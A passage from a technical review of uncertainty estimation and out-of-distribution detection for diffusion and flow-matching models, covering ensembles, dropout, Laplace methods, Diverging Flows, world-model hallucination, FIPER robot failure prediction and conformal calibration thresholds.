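The identity also requires the velocity to point towards a posterior mean. Training encourages this only where there are training data. For an unfamiliar condition, the network still returns a velocity, but nothing ensures that it points towards an average of valid outputs.

A network that responds smoothly to its conditions may return the same output f for an unfamiliar condition, whatever the starting noise. Its velocity is then (f − x)/(1 − s), so J is −I/(1 − s), and the identity gives a covariance of zero. The path is straight, and successive predictions are identical. The divergence score, the acceleration and the variance of predictions are therefore all zero, whether f is right or wrong.

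Rao and colleagues reply with examples in which unfamiliar conditions produced sharply curved, irregular paths. One comes from a small model they trained on six conditions and tested on three new ones that lay between those six. They displayed the new condition with the most curved paths, so the example does not show what usually happens. Its samples had a spread of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for a familiar condition with one kind of output and 0.75 for a familiar condition with two. A threshold on spread that flagged the unfamiliar condition would also have flagged the familiar condition with two kinds of output. The new conditions had no correct outputs, so the experiment could not test for confident errors.

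Lv and colleagues state that their method assumes a converged network. Negative variances are one visible sign that a network does not satisfy the identity, since a true variance cannot be negative. Replacing them with zero hides this sign and makes the network appear certain. Positive variances do not guarantee that the network satisfies the identity, because a wrong field can also produce plausible variances.

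The methods with learned variances do not depend on the identity in the same way, but their variance also comes from a network trained only on familiar data, so it can be wrong in the same places as the velocity. Han and colleagues' correlations with distance from the data are relevant evidence, although they come from images generated under familiar conditions or without any condition.

Sobieski and colleagues define local intrinsic dimension on the set of outputs the model can produce, rather than on the real data, so it is meaningful even where the model is wrong. Their results on hands suggest that some invalid outputs have extra dimensions. But an incorrect output can also have an ordinary dimension, as is likely when a model asked for a blue triangle draws a red one.

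## Uncertainty signals from disagreement among models or samples

A network can be wrong about an unfamiliar condition even when its sampling path is straight and its predictions stay constant. Training several networks on the same data may expose the mistake, because they may make different ones. Sethi and colleagues trained ten arrow models with different random seeds, and the models agreed at familiar angles but not at unseen ones.

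### Why models differ outside the data

A model with two weights shows why separately trained models can disagree on inputs unlike their training data. Let its output be w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example. Gradient descent changes w₂ in proportion to x₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. If the data determine that w₁ = 1, every trained model returns 1 for the input (1, 0). For (1, 2), each model returns 1 + 2w₂, which depends on its own starting value of w₂.

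If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance among models at (1, 2) is 4α². Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the general formula for models of this kind:

variance among models = α² × (length of the part of the input perpendicular to all training inputs)²

This length is zero for any combination of training inputs and grows as an input moves away from them, so the models disagree on inputs that the training data doesn't cover. The size of the disagreement is less informative because it also depends on the size of the starting weights. A developer who starts from weights ten times smaller gets a tenth of the spread but knows no more about w₂. Disagreement can therefore rank inputs, but a threshold chosen for one training set-up may be useless for another.

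### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

When each model can generate many samples, the law of total variance splits their spread in two:

total variance = average variance within models + variance of the models' means

The first term measures ambiguity, since even a single model produces that variety. The second measures ignorance, since it would be zero if all the models had learned the same answer from the data. Suppose three models generate four numbers each. In the familiar condition, −1 and +1 are both valid. In the unfamiliar condition, only one value is valid, and the training data do not determine which.

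| Condition | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.6 |

In the unfamiliar condition, the average variance within models is 0.007. The models' means are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, with a variance of 0.64, so nearly all the spread reflects ignorance. In the familiar condition, the variance within models is 1.11. The models' means are 0, 0.5 and −0.5, with a variance of 0.25, which looks like a moderate amount of ignorance.

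But three identical models would also have different means after only four samples each. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging*, derive the size of this effect. With K samples per model, sampling noise adds on average

(variance within models)/K

to the variance of the means. Here that is 1.11/4 = 0.28, so the corrected ignorance is 0.25 − 0.28 = −0.03, or practically zero. (An estimate corrected this way can come out slightly negative by chance.) Without the correction, ambiguous conditions always look like cases of ignorance, and more so the fewer samples each model generates.

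Subtraction works well only with many models and samples, which take too much compute for large images. Wu and colleagues instead reduce the noise by pairing each random draw ε with its negative, −ε. In an exact model of the two-point data, ε and −ε lead to opposite values, so every pair averages to 0 and the sampling noise in the mean disappears. The gain is smaller when outputs respond less symmetrically to the noise.

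Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues (2022), in *Generative models uncertainty estimation*, compute the same split from pairs of samples. The ambiguity is half the average squared difference between two samples from one model, and the total is the same quantity for samples from two different models. They propose training two small networks to predict these quantities for each condition, so users do not have to run all the models.

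Comparing means can miss a disagreement. If one model generates −1 and +1 equally often and another always generates 0, both means are 0. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, compare whole distributions using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are:

disagreement = average similarity within models − average similarity between models

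With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the two models above have a disagreement of 0.39. The estimate leaves out each sample's similarity to itself, which removes the sampling noise. If the kernel is x·y, the estimate equals the corrected variance of the means. Gruber and Buettner recommend at least ten models and at least as many samples from each.

The split can also classify legitimate variety as ignorance. On Push-T, the robot policies made 97.6% of their attempts in their preferred direction, which depended on the seed. If the two directions are coded as −1 and +1 and half the models prefer each, the variance is 0.09 within models and 0.91 between them. The models do differ in how often they turn each way, but both directions are valid.

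### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

Training an ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much computation as training one. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) trains ten networks to convert images of tissue from one stain to another, and maps the variance among their outputs at each pixel. The extra computation is a serious obstacle for larger models. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) calls it prohibitive and uses dropout instead.

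Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If a developer keeps it on during generation, each random pattern of missing parts acts as a slightly different model. This needs only one training run, but how many parts the developer switches off affects how much the outputs spread. Keeping dropout on also weakens the network. On CIFAR-10, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* that FID worsened from 4.83 to at best 5.85, even when they combined several dropout patterns. A developer can avoid this loss by generating the sample without dropout and using the patterns only to measure uncertainty.

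The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained model's weights could move without making the training loss much worse. Near the trained value θ̂ of a single weight, the loss is roughly ½h(θ − θ̂)² plus a constant, where h is the curvature. The approximation treats the weight as Gaussian with mean θ̂ and variance 1/h, so a weight that the data barely constrain gets a large variance. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix H and the covariance is its inverse, H⁻¹.

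Practitioners often add a small number λ to the curvature so that the inverse exists. In the two-weight model, the data provide no curvature for w₂, so its variance is 1/λ, which again depends on a setting rather than on the data. For a network with a hundred million weights, H would have 10¹⁶ entries, so most methods cover only the last layer and ignore correlations between weights. All the models drawn this way are also close to the finished one, so they probably share its larger mistakes.

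Razafindralambo and colleagues found that averaging several models' scores at every sampling step, which could cancel individual errors, did not reliably improve the samples. Averaging five CIFAR-10 models lowered the training loss from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but FID worsened from 4.79 to 4.98. With four models of portrait photographs, averaging improved FID from 24.2 to 23.4, but the best single model reached 21.7, and choosing one model at random for each image reached 20.4.

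Averaging the predictions of several models may create blends. Suppose one model of the two-point data places the boundary between −1 and +1 at −0.1, and another places it at +0.1. For a point at 0, at low noise, the first model predicts +1 and the second predicts −1. The average is 0, which is not a valid value. Razafindralambo and colleagues did not count blends, so this is only a possible explanation.

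### Comparing images by content

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the Laplace approximation to find bad images. They generate an image from starting noise, then draw five new sets of last-layer weights and generate an image from the same noise with each. Different noise would make the images differ simply because many images are valid.

Pixel-by-pixel differences between images are a poor measure of disagreement. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes completely, but a viewer would hardly notice. An earlier method, BayesDiff, measures variance in pixels, and most of the images it rated as uncertain had cluttered backgrounds. Jazbec and colleagues' signal had the same fault when they computed it from pixels.

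They therefore use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to convert each image into a list of features, so that images with similar content have similar features. The signal is the entropy of a Gaussian whose features are independent and have the same variances as those of the generated images. This entropy equals half the sum of the logarithms of the variances, plus a constant.

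To test it, they generated 12,000 ImageNet images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones, so it measures variety. The results below are for the UViT model.

| Filter | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
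| Random choice | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Sensitivity of the score to small perturbations | 9.20 | 61.8% | 73.5% |
| Jazbec and colleagues | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism (similarity to real images) | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Realism raised precision much more but lost more variety. Combining it with the uncertainty signal lowered FID further, to 7.60, so the signal contains information that similarity to real images does not. Part of the loss in recall occurs because some classes have higher uncertainty than others, so the filter removes more of their images.

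The full method adds 250 network runs to the 50 needed to generate an image. On a second model, ADM, a version with one extra image and 25 extra runs kept most of the benefit (FID 10.36, against 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random choice). The method relies on CLIP, which limits it to natural images.

Jazbec and colleagues describe the signal as mainly reflecting ignorance. Fixing the noise removes most of the ambiguity, but some can remain because slightly different models can map the same noise to different modes. If the boundary between −1 and +1 lies at 0 for one model and at 0.02 for another, a run that starts at 0.01 ends at +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and both results are valid. In the experiment, many of the most uncertain images had obvious faults. But every class was familiar, so the experiment did not test how the signal behaves for unfamiliar conditions.

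### Following uncertain weights through a run

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, argue that BayesDiff mixes ignorance with the noise of the sampler, and that the last layer contains too little of the model's uncertainty. Their method, FLARE, calculates the effect of uncertain weights during a single run. Each step of the sampler computes

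next point = a·x − b·(predicted noise) + fresh noise

where a and b are known numbers. FLARE starts from zero variance and updates it with

new variance = a² × old variance + b² × (variance of the predicted noise due to uncertain weights)

The calculation excludes the fresh noise because it would add ambiguity. The last term comes from applying the Laplace approximation to a random selection of weights from all layers. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error from using only m weights shrinks like 1/√m, but they have no such guarantee for using the last layer alone.

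The update has no term for how the predicted noise changes when the point moves. This effect magnifies small displacements near a decision between modes, so FLARE may underestimate uncertainty there.

They tested FLARE on artificial time series, keeping the least uncertain half of the generated samples, or the least uncertain quarter for waves of changing frequency. They then trained a classifier to tell generated samples from training data. The table shows the percentage by which filtering reduced the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. For example, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% gives a value of 50%.

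| Data | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sine wave | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves of changing frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

Gupta and colleagues also report 76% for FLARE on damped waves, which would not change the ranking of the methods. On a grid of nine clusters, FLARE assigned high uncertainty to blends between clusters, while the other two methods assigned low uncertainty. This suggests that a signal for ignorance can detect some failures of mode selection, because the training data constrain the network poorly between modes. The evidence is limited to small artificial data sets, and testing whether samples are realistic cannot show how much ambiguity remains in the signal.

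### Where spread tracks error

Disagreement among samples tracked error in simulated air flow through scramjets, engines for flight above five times the speed of sound. *A fully GPU-based workflow for building physics emulators of hypersonic flows* (2026) held out the 10% of simulated cases with the most unusual designs and flight speeds. A flow-matching model predicted each flow from ten different noise draws, and the researchers averaged the results over three training seeds. For total pressure, the spread of the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the error. The correlations were lower for two deterministic models, each with an ensemble of three seeds.

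Each case has one correct steady flow, so the spread could not come from several valid outputs. In such a task, even samples from a single model can reveal gaps in what it has learned. The extrapolation was mild, though, since the flow-matching model's pressure error rose only from 8.5% on familiar cases to 9.9% on the unusual ones. The deterministic models were also more accurate, with errors of 4.0% and 3.1% on the unusual cases.

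Gruber and Buettner tested disagreement on handwritten digits, which have many valid forms. They made 20 training sets of 60,000 images with a program that produces unlimited variations of real digits, and trained a diffusion model on each set. For each kind of digit, they compared the variance among the 20 models with the distance between the generated and true distributions. The correlation was about 0.95 and stayed high when they trained all the models on the same data set.

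The spread of samples from one model did not track this distance well. It did track the average error against individual real images, which is large when a digit has many valid forms, even if the model is perfect. In this experiment, spread within a model mostly measured ambiguity, while variance among models measured error in the distribution.

The correlation of 0.95 is partly built in. Gruber and Buettner prove that

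expected squared distance to the true distribution = bias + variance among models

where bias is the squared distance between the average model and the truth. The bias was small for these digits, so the variance made up most of the distance that it was supposed to predict.

### When models agree and are wrong

Developers can calculate the variance among models without knowing the truth, but not the bias. Gruber and Buettner reduced the digit 0 to about 1% of each training set. After five passes through the data, the models began to lose the ability to generate 0s properly. The bias rose while the variance kept falling, so a developer watching only the disagreement would have concluded that the models were improving.

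Models trained in the same way often share their errors. If several networks learn Chen's ramp between −1 and +1 with the same width, they all map a given noisy point to the same invalid value. In Sun and colleagues' weather experiment, none of the five networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the lowest pressures observed. Razafindralambo and colleagues cite earlier findings that diffusion models with different starting weights, or even different architectures, tend to learn similar functions.

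Encouraging models to differ helps only partly. Anderlini and colleagues trained an ensemble of GANs to simulate a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider. They rewarded the GANs for differing from one another, and gradually removed this reward during training. They trained the models on one range of particle momentum and direction, then tested them in bands increasingly far outside it. The ensemble's error bounds widened with distance and were wider than those from dropout, but both methods understated the error in the furthest bands.

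They checked the share of pions, a common kind of particle, that the detector would mistake for another kind. For pions mistaken for muons, the trend in the training range continued outside it, and the bounds contained the true value in most bands. For pions mistaken for kaons, the true share fell at first and then rose. Nothing in the training data indicated this turn, so nothing in the data would cause the models to disagree about it.

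*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for five models that predict what an agent will observe after a series of actions. Their disagreement correlated at 0.68 with their error on data from a policy performing a task, but at only 0.03 on data from random behaviour. The predictions also moved towards the training data, which would make the models agree more as they became less accurate.

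Disagreement can even fall when outputs become unreliable. Wu and colleagues found this in models that predict how cells look after a treatment, so they used low variance as a sign of unreliable output. They used dropout to draw four models and generated four samples from each. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unreliable images from two collections of cell images. "Ambiguity" is the variance within models, measured with paired noise.

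| Change from training | Ambiguity | Ignorance, independent noise | Ignorance, paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments and brightness | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| New brightness, first collection | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| New cell types | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| New brightness, second collection | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

If high disagreement were treated as the warning, the values in the last column would be between 0.11 and about 0.2, far worse than chance. The last row also shows why sampling noise matters. In that row, the ambiguity tended to rise while the ignorance term fell, and with independent noise the leaked ambiguity hid the fall. For new cell types both terms fell, so the leak did no harm. Wu and colleagues warn that the direction of the signal needs checking again in every new setting, which requires examples of known failures.

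Agreement can also hide ignorance when no model has made a mistake. In Young's main example, a hidden coin flip determines the answer to one question, but the training data contain only random answers to an unrelated question. The best prediction for the first question is fifty-fifty. If training leads every model to this prediction, their disagreement is zero, and the law of total variance counts all the uncertainty as ambiguity. More answers to the unrelated question would not reduce this uncertainty, but it is still ignorance, because a single answer to the first question would remove it.

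Only the right kind of data can reduce a model's ignorance, and disagreement does not reliably show when the data are the wrong kind. A separate measure of how far an input lies from the training data can help. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, combining such a measure with disagreement ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

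## Detecting inputs the model was not trained for

A program could check each condition before generating from it and refuse any unlike those in the training data. One check is to train a generative model on the conditions and reject any with a low likelihood, meaning a low probability density under that model.

### Why likelihood fails

Density is probability per unit of volume, so the point with the highest density need not resemble anything the distribution produces. Suppose images consist of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian pixel values. Apart from a constant, an image's log-density is minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical image and 0 for a uniformly grey image with every value at 0. The grey image therefore has the highest density, although the distribution practically never produces anything like it. Its log-density is 1,536 above the typical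 value, while the log-densities of typical images have a standard deviation of only 39.

Trained models behave similarly. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) describes a "likelihood paradox": generative models often assign high likelihood to simple inputs from outside their training data. It reports that correcting for an input's simplicity, or using several models, has had limited success. Rejecting unusually high likelihoods as well would catch the grey image but not a bright one in which every value is 1. The squares of that image's values add up to 3,072, so its density is typical.

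In *Flow Mismatching*, Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026) compare velocities instead. They train a flow-matching model on pictures of flawless products, mix a test picture y with noise x₀ in the usual way, and compare the network's velocity with y − x₀, the velocity that leads from the noise to y. A defect should make the two differ, because the network has only learned to generate flawless products. They prove that, for an exact model, the average squared difference, suitably weighted, equals the uncertainty about y given the noisy picture plus a term that measures how much the scores of noisy test pictures differ from those of noisy normal pictures.

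The score term is zero for normal images and never negative, but the total can be lower for an abnormal image than for a normal one because the uncertainty term also changes. In the Gaussian example at s = 0.5, the average squared error of the predicted clean image is 0.5 per pixel for normal images, 0.5 for the uniformly bright image and 0.25 for the grey one. This may matter little in a factory, where defects usually add unexpected detail, but the total is not a general test of whether an image is familiar.

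### The smoothness argument

Tsakonas and colleagues also ask what an ordinary flow-matching model does when it generates from an invalid condition. Let u be the constant velocity that leads from the noise to the correct output, and let E(c) be the average squared difference between u and the network's velocity under condition c. Suppose the size of the velocity never exceeds M, and a change in the condition changes the velocity by at most K times as much. For a valid condition c and an invalid condition c̃,

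|E(c̃) − E(c)| ≤ 2K(M + ‖u‖)·‖c̃ − c‖

Training makes E(c) small for valid conditions, and networks tend to learn smooth functions, for which K is small. If c̃ is close to c, E(c̃) must be small too. The model therefore turns noise into a plausible output as efficiently as it does for a valid condition, with no sign that c̃ is invalid.

The inequality is correct, but it barely constrains E unless c̃ is very close to c, and small changes across many dimensions add up to a large distance. One of their models takes a temperature map of 64 × 64 values, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Changing every value by 0.1, or about 5 K, moves the map a distance of 6.4. With K = 1, the bound then allows E to rise to roughly a third of the squared velocity, which would be easy to notice. K can't be very small, because a forecast has to respond to the current weather.

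Tsakonas and colleagues look for a warning by measuring how far a path strays from the straight line between its starting noise and its final output. They average this deviation over the components and sum it over the sampling steps. In one experiment, a model turned handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers, and the invalid conditions were pictures of clothing. The path score of an ordinary model separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of only 0.527, barely above chance. Nearness to the digits does not explain the missing warning here, because the clothing pictures are so far from any digit that the inequality sets no useful limit for them.

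Nor does a straight path require a small E, since a model that heads directly for the wrong output has a large one.

### Training a model to react to invalid conditions

Tsakonas and colleagues propose a training method, Diverging Flows, that makes paths bend when the condition is invalid. It adds two penalties to the usual squared error. Both compare the velocities for a valid condition c and an invalid condition c̃ at the same noisy point x:

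repulsion = max(0, ‖u − v(x, c)‖ − ‖u − v(x, c̃)‖ + m_r)

direction = max(0, d(u, v(x, c)) − d(u, v(x, c̃)) + m_c)

where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two velocities. The repulsion penalty disappears once the velocity for c̃ is further from u than the velocity for c by at least the margin m_r. The direction penalty does the same for angles. If m_c = 0.9 and the velocity for c is exactly right, the velocity for c̃ has to point at least 84° away from u.

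The invalid examples are usually made from the valid ones with projected gradient descent (PGD), a technique from research on adversarial attacks. For each number in a valid condition, PGD computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the velocity error. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that increases the error and repeats this a few times, keeping each number within a set radius ε of its original value.

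Tsakonas and colleagues prove that a path that deviates from a straight line must have at least a certain amount of acceleration. But the repulsion penalty does not require paths to bend, since it would also disappear if invalid conditions led straight to a distant wrong output. The direction penalty makes this harder, because no single output lies in a wrong direction from every noisy point. The evidence that paths bend is therefore experimental.

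In the spiral test, the condition is a point on a spiral in a plane, and the model predicts the next ten positions along it. Invalid conditions are points elsewhere in the surrounding square. The weather model predicts surface temperature six hours ahead, and its invalid conditions are real maps with an artificial hotspot added to a cold region. The table gives the AUROC for separating invalid from valid conditions.

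| Signal | Spiral | Weather | Clothing instead of digits | Japanese characters instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 0.566 | 0.512 | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| Path deviation, ordinary model | 0.594 | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.688 | 0.863 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Path deviation, Diverging Flows with PGD | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.860 |

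The likelihood here is the density of the generated output given the condition, not the density of the condition. A model that confidently generates a wrong output assigns it a high density, so these values near 0.5 are not examples of the likelihood paradox.

Diverging Flows barely changed the weather forecast error (8.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the ordinary model), and computing the path score adds less than 1% to generation time. The ensemble takes three times as much computation but reduced the forecast error by about 17%.

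### How much depends on the invalid examples

Detection was much worse when the invalid examples did not suit the task. On weather, AUROC fell from 0.991 with PGD to 0.733 when Tsakonas and colleagues made invalid examples by shearing, distorting or partly erasing the maps. For digits, these distortions worked better than PGD, giving 0.987 on clothing and 0.892 on Japanese characters. Using invalid examples from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, gave only 0.710 and 0.572 respectively.

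These results suggest that the penalties train the model to react to departures from the data similar to those used in training, rather than to test validity in general. PGD and hotspots both change temperatures but leave coastlines and mountains in place, whereas shearing moves them. This may be why PGD worked better on weather.

Resemblance between the invalid examples and the test points does not fully explain how well detection works. On the spiral, drawing invalid examples at random from the whole square gave an AUROC of only 0.662, although the test points came from the same square. Detection with PGD examples was almost perfect, although these stay close to the spiral and over half of the square lies more than 0.1 away from it. Examples near the boundary of the valid region apparently also shape the model's behaviour further out.

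Detection also depends on the settings. On weather data, AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.992 depending on the margins, penalty weights and PGD radius. Forecast error did not indicate which settings were good, and it was lowest for the setting with the worst detection. A developer therefore needs invalid test inputs to tune the detector, even though it is meant to work without them.

Tsakonas and colleagues also fed the weather model random noise and pictures of digits and clothing, and its path score separated all of them perfectly from real maps. They report no such test for the ordinary model, so the penalties may not fully explain the result. The hotspots they tested were physically impossible, and they did not test inputs that are possible but absent from the record, such as an unprecedented storm. Yet they cite as a motivation the weather model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong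 cyclones.

An existing method, DiffPath, detected invalid inputs slightly better than Diverging Flows without using any invalid examples. It trains a separate diffusion model on valid data, computes several statistics of the model's path for each input, and rejects inputs whose statistics are unusual. Its best version reached 0.993 on weather, 0.991 on clothing and 0.929 on Japanese characters. The main advantage of Diverging Flows is therefore that it uses one model both to generate outputs and to detect invalid inputs.

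### Do paths bend for unfamiliar conditions?

In the ordinary models that Tsakonas and colleagues tested, paths bent only slightly more for invalid conditions than for valid ones. But Rao and colleagues, whose denoising acceleration relies on such bending, found sharply bent paths.

Their measure of bending is probably not the reason. In Rao and colleagues' failure tests, a straightness measure similar to the path-deviation score detected 65% of failures on average, about as many as acceleration did.

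A more likely reason is what the neighbouring training conditions look like. Suppose an unfamiliar condition lies halfway between familiar conditions A and B, and the network's velocity there is the average of its velocities for A and B. If A has the single valid output a and B has the single valid output b, the average is

v = ((a + b)/2 − x)/(1 − s)

which leads in a straight line to (a + b)/2, whether or not that is valid. If B has two valid outputs, its posterior mean moves during the run. The average then contains part of that movement, so the path bends. The bend comes from ambiguity at B, not from the fact that the condition is unfamiliar.

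Rao and colleagues trained their small model on six conditions evenly spaced around a circle. In order, these conditions had two, one, one, two, two and one kinds of output, so only one of the six gaps lies between two conditions with a single kind. At least two of the three unfamiliar conditions were therefore next to a training condition with two kinds of output. The researchers displayed only the most curved case.

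On the spiral, by contrast, every valid condition has practically one correct continuation, and nearby conditions have similar ones, so averaging them gives straight paths. Tsakonas and colleagues also ran a version in which every valid condition had the same set of possible outputs. An ordinary network can ignore the condition in that task, so its path score's AUROC of 0.495, close to chance, is unsurprising.

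The robot examples are also a selected sample, because Rao and colleagues report unfamiliar states mainly from failed runs with collisions or jitter. This leaves out unfamiliar states that the robot handled well and those in which it moved smoothly but did the wrong thing. Human demonstrators also act differently in similar situations, so many neighbouring conditions are probably ambiguous.

Both findings can therefore be correct. A decisive experiment would train one ordinary model on some conditions with one valid output and others with several, then test it on randomly chosen unfamiliar conditions with known correct outputs, at several distances from the training conditions. The informative cases would be unfamiliar conditions whose closest training conditions each have one valid output. If their paths stayed straight even when the output was wrong, bending would indicate only ambiguity.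 If their paths bent more as the distance grew, bending would also indicate that the model was not trained for the input.

### World models and data coverage

A related signal tracked errors in a world model, which predicts what an agent will see after each action so that the agent can plan ahead. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation and arcade games, and kept another 10 tasks for testing. The whole collection contains 427 hours of video with recorded actions.

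They argue that hallucinations, here fluent videos that depart from the real dynamics, occur mainly where training data are sparse, and distinguish three kinds:

- Wrong scene. The model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- Ignored action. The video looks plausible but hardly depends on what the agent does.
- Impossible event. In the game Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a goal.

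Three signals for detecting unfamiliar inputs need no labels. The first is how much a predicted frame's compressed form changes when it is decoded into a picture and compressed again. The second is how much the predicted clean frame changes between sampling steps, and the third is the variance among predictions made from different noise. Fast movement raises all three, so each signal is divided by the amount of movement typical of the task.

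On 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the accuracy of the predicted video. In most of these simulators, the state and the action largely determine the next frame, so variance among samples can reflect gaps in what the model has learned, as it did for simulated air flow.

The compression test could miss an error if the model turns an unfamiliar maze into a familiar one, because a second compression may leave the familiar maze unchanged. Comparing the original frame with its reconstruction would reveal this error. On the 10 unseen tasks, though, the signal was high before further training and fell sharply after it, so substitutions apparently rarely came through a second compression unchanged.

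The training data were uneven, with 20 tasks supplying 26% of all frames and another 20 supplying 0.7%. Hansen and Wang therefore continued training with every task sampled equally often. This improved predicted videos and raised the quality of frame reconstruction by about 0.5 decibels. The same amount of extra training with ordinary sampling made no difference to reconstruction.

They then trained the model further on 50 new runs for each of several tasks, including the 10 unseen ones, and varied how they collected the runs. The table shows how well an agent performed on the unseen tasks when it planned with the model. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

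| New training runs | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest predicted hallucination | 0.325 |
| Expert agent | 0.362 |
| Human players | 0.362 |

The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little. Still, runs chosen by the compression signal helped nearly as much as expert runs, which suggests that the signal identifies gaps in the data that are worth filling. Adding random runs made the predicted videos far more accurate but lowered the planning score, probably because those runs rarely included the situations that matter for the task.

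Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage rather than architecture. Their experiments show that better coverage helps, but they kept the architecture fixed, so they cannot say how much a different architecture would help with the same data.

### Predicting robot failures at runtime

A robot needs a warning while it is still acting. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a system that scores both observations and actions. It needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure.

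The observation check gives two networks the robot model's internal description of the scene. One has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given scene. The other learns to predict this output on successful runs. A large prediction error suggests that the scene is unlike any in those runs. The check uses the internal description because it leaves out visual details that do not affect the robot's behaviour.

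For the action check, the robot model generates between 30 and 256 possible movements, each from different noise. The program divides space into cells, counts how many movements put the gripper in each cell at each moment, and computes the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of movements in a cell. If half the movements go to one cell on the left of an obstacle and half to one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the movements spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits.

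Entropy is therefore fairly low when the model chooses between a few clear options, whereas variance would be large. This makes entropy better than variance at separating ambiguity from confusion, but the separation is not complete, since six equally good options give 2.6 bits. Entropy also can't detect when a model makes the same wrong movement every time, because it is then 0.

FIPER adds up each of its two signals over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Its tests covered three simulated and two real tasks, with altered objects or starting positions to cause failures.

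| Method | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Observation check alone | 89% | 55% |
| Action check alone | 92% | 44% |
| Both together (FIPER) | 92% | 35% |

On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the maximum run length. Combining the checks reduced false alarms without missing more failures, which supports the idea that failures tend to involve both unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions. False alarms occurred in only 7% of successful runs when the robot pushed a chair under a table, but in 56% of them on Push-T, the block-turning task. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each. The researchers also chose the number of steps and the type of threshold based on results from these tasks, so FIPER may perform worse on a new task.

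Rao and colleagues retested FIPER on four larger robot models, with thresholds set for about 10% false alarms. FIPER detected 55% of failures on average, the same as its action check alone, while its observation check alone detected 40%. The much lower false-alarm rate probably explains part of the drop from 92%, although the models and tasks also differed.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

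Every detector needs a threshold, and conformal calibration sets one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. For a robot, it works as follows:

1. Collect M successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest value that the signal reaches in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and compute k = (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest of the M recorded values as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

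With M = 50 and α = 0.1, k is 45.9 rounded up, or 46. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the other 50, its highest value is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This reasoning works for any signal and any distribution.

The number of calibration runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 50 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/51, about 2%, and with 10 runs the limit is 1/11, about 9%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. Across sets of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate varies around 9.8% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

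These steps use no examples of failure, so the method cannot limit how many failures the detector misses. A signal made of random numbers would satisfy the guarantee, yet with α = 0.1 it would miss about 90% of failures. In their spiral test, Tsakonas and colleagues calibrated each real signal to accept at least 95% of valid conditions. The ordinary path score still missed 94.5% of invalid conditions and the ensemble missed 88.8%, while Diverging Flows missed 1%.

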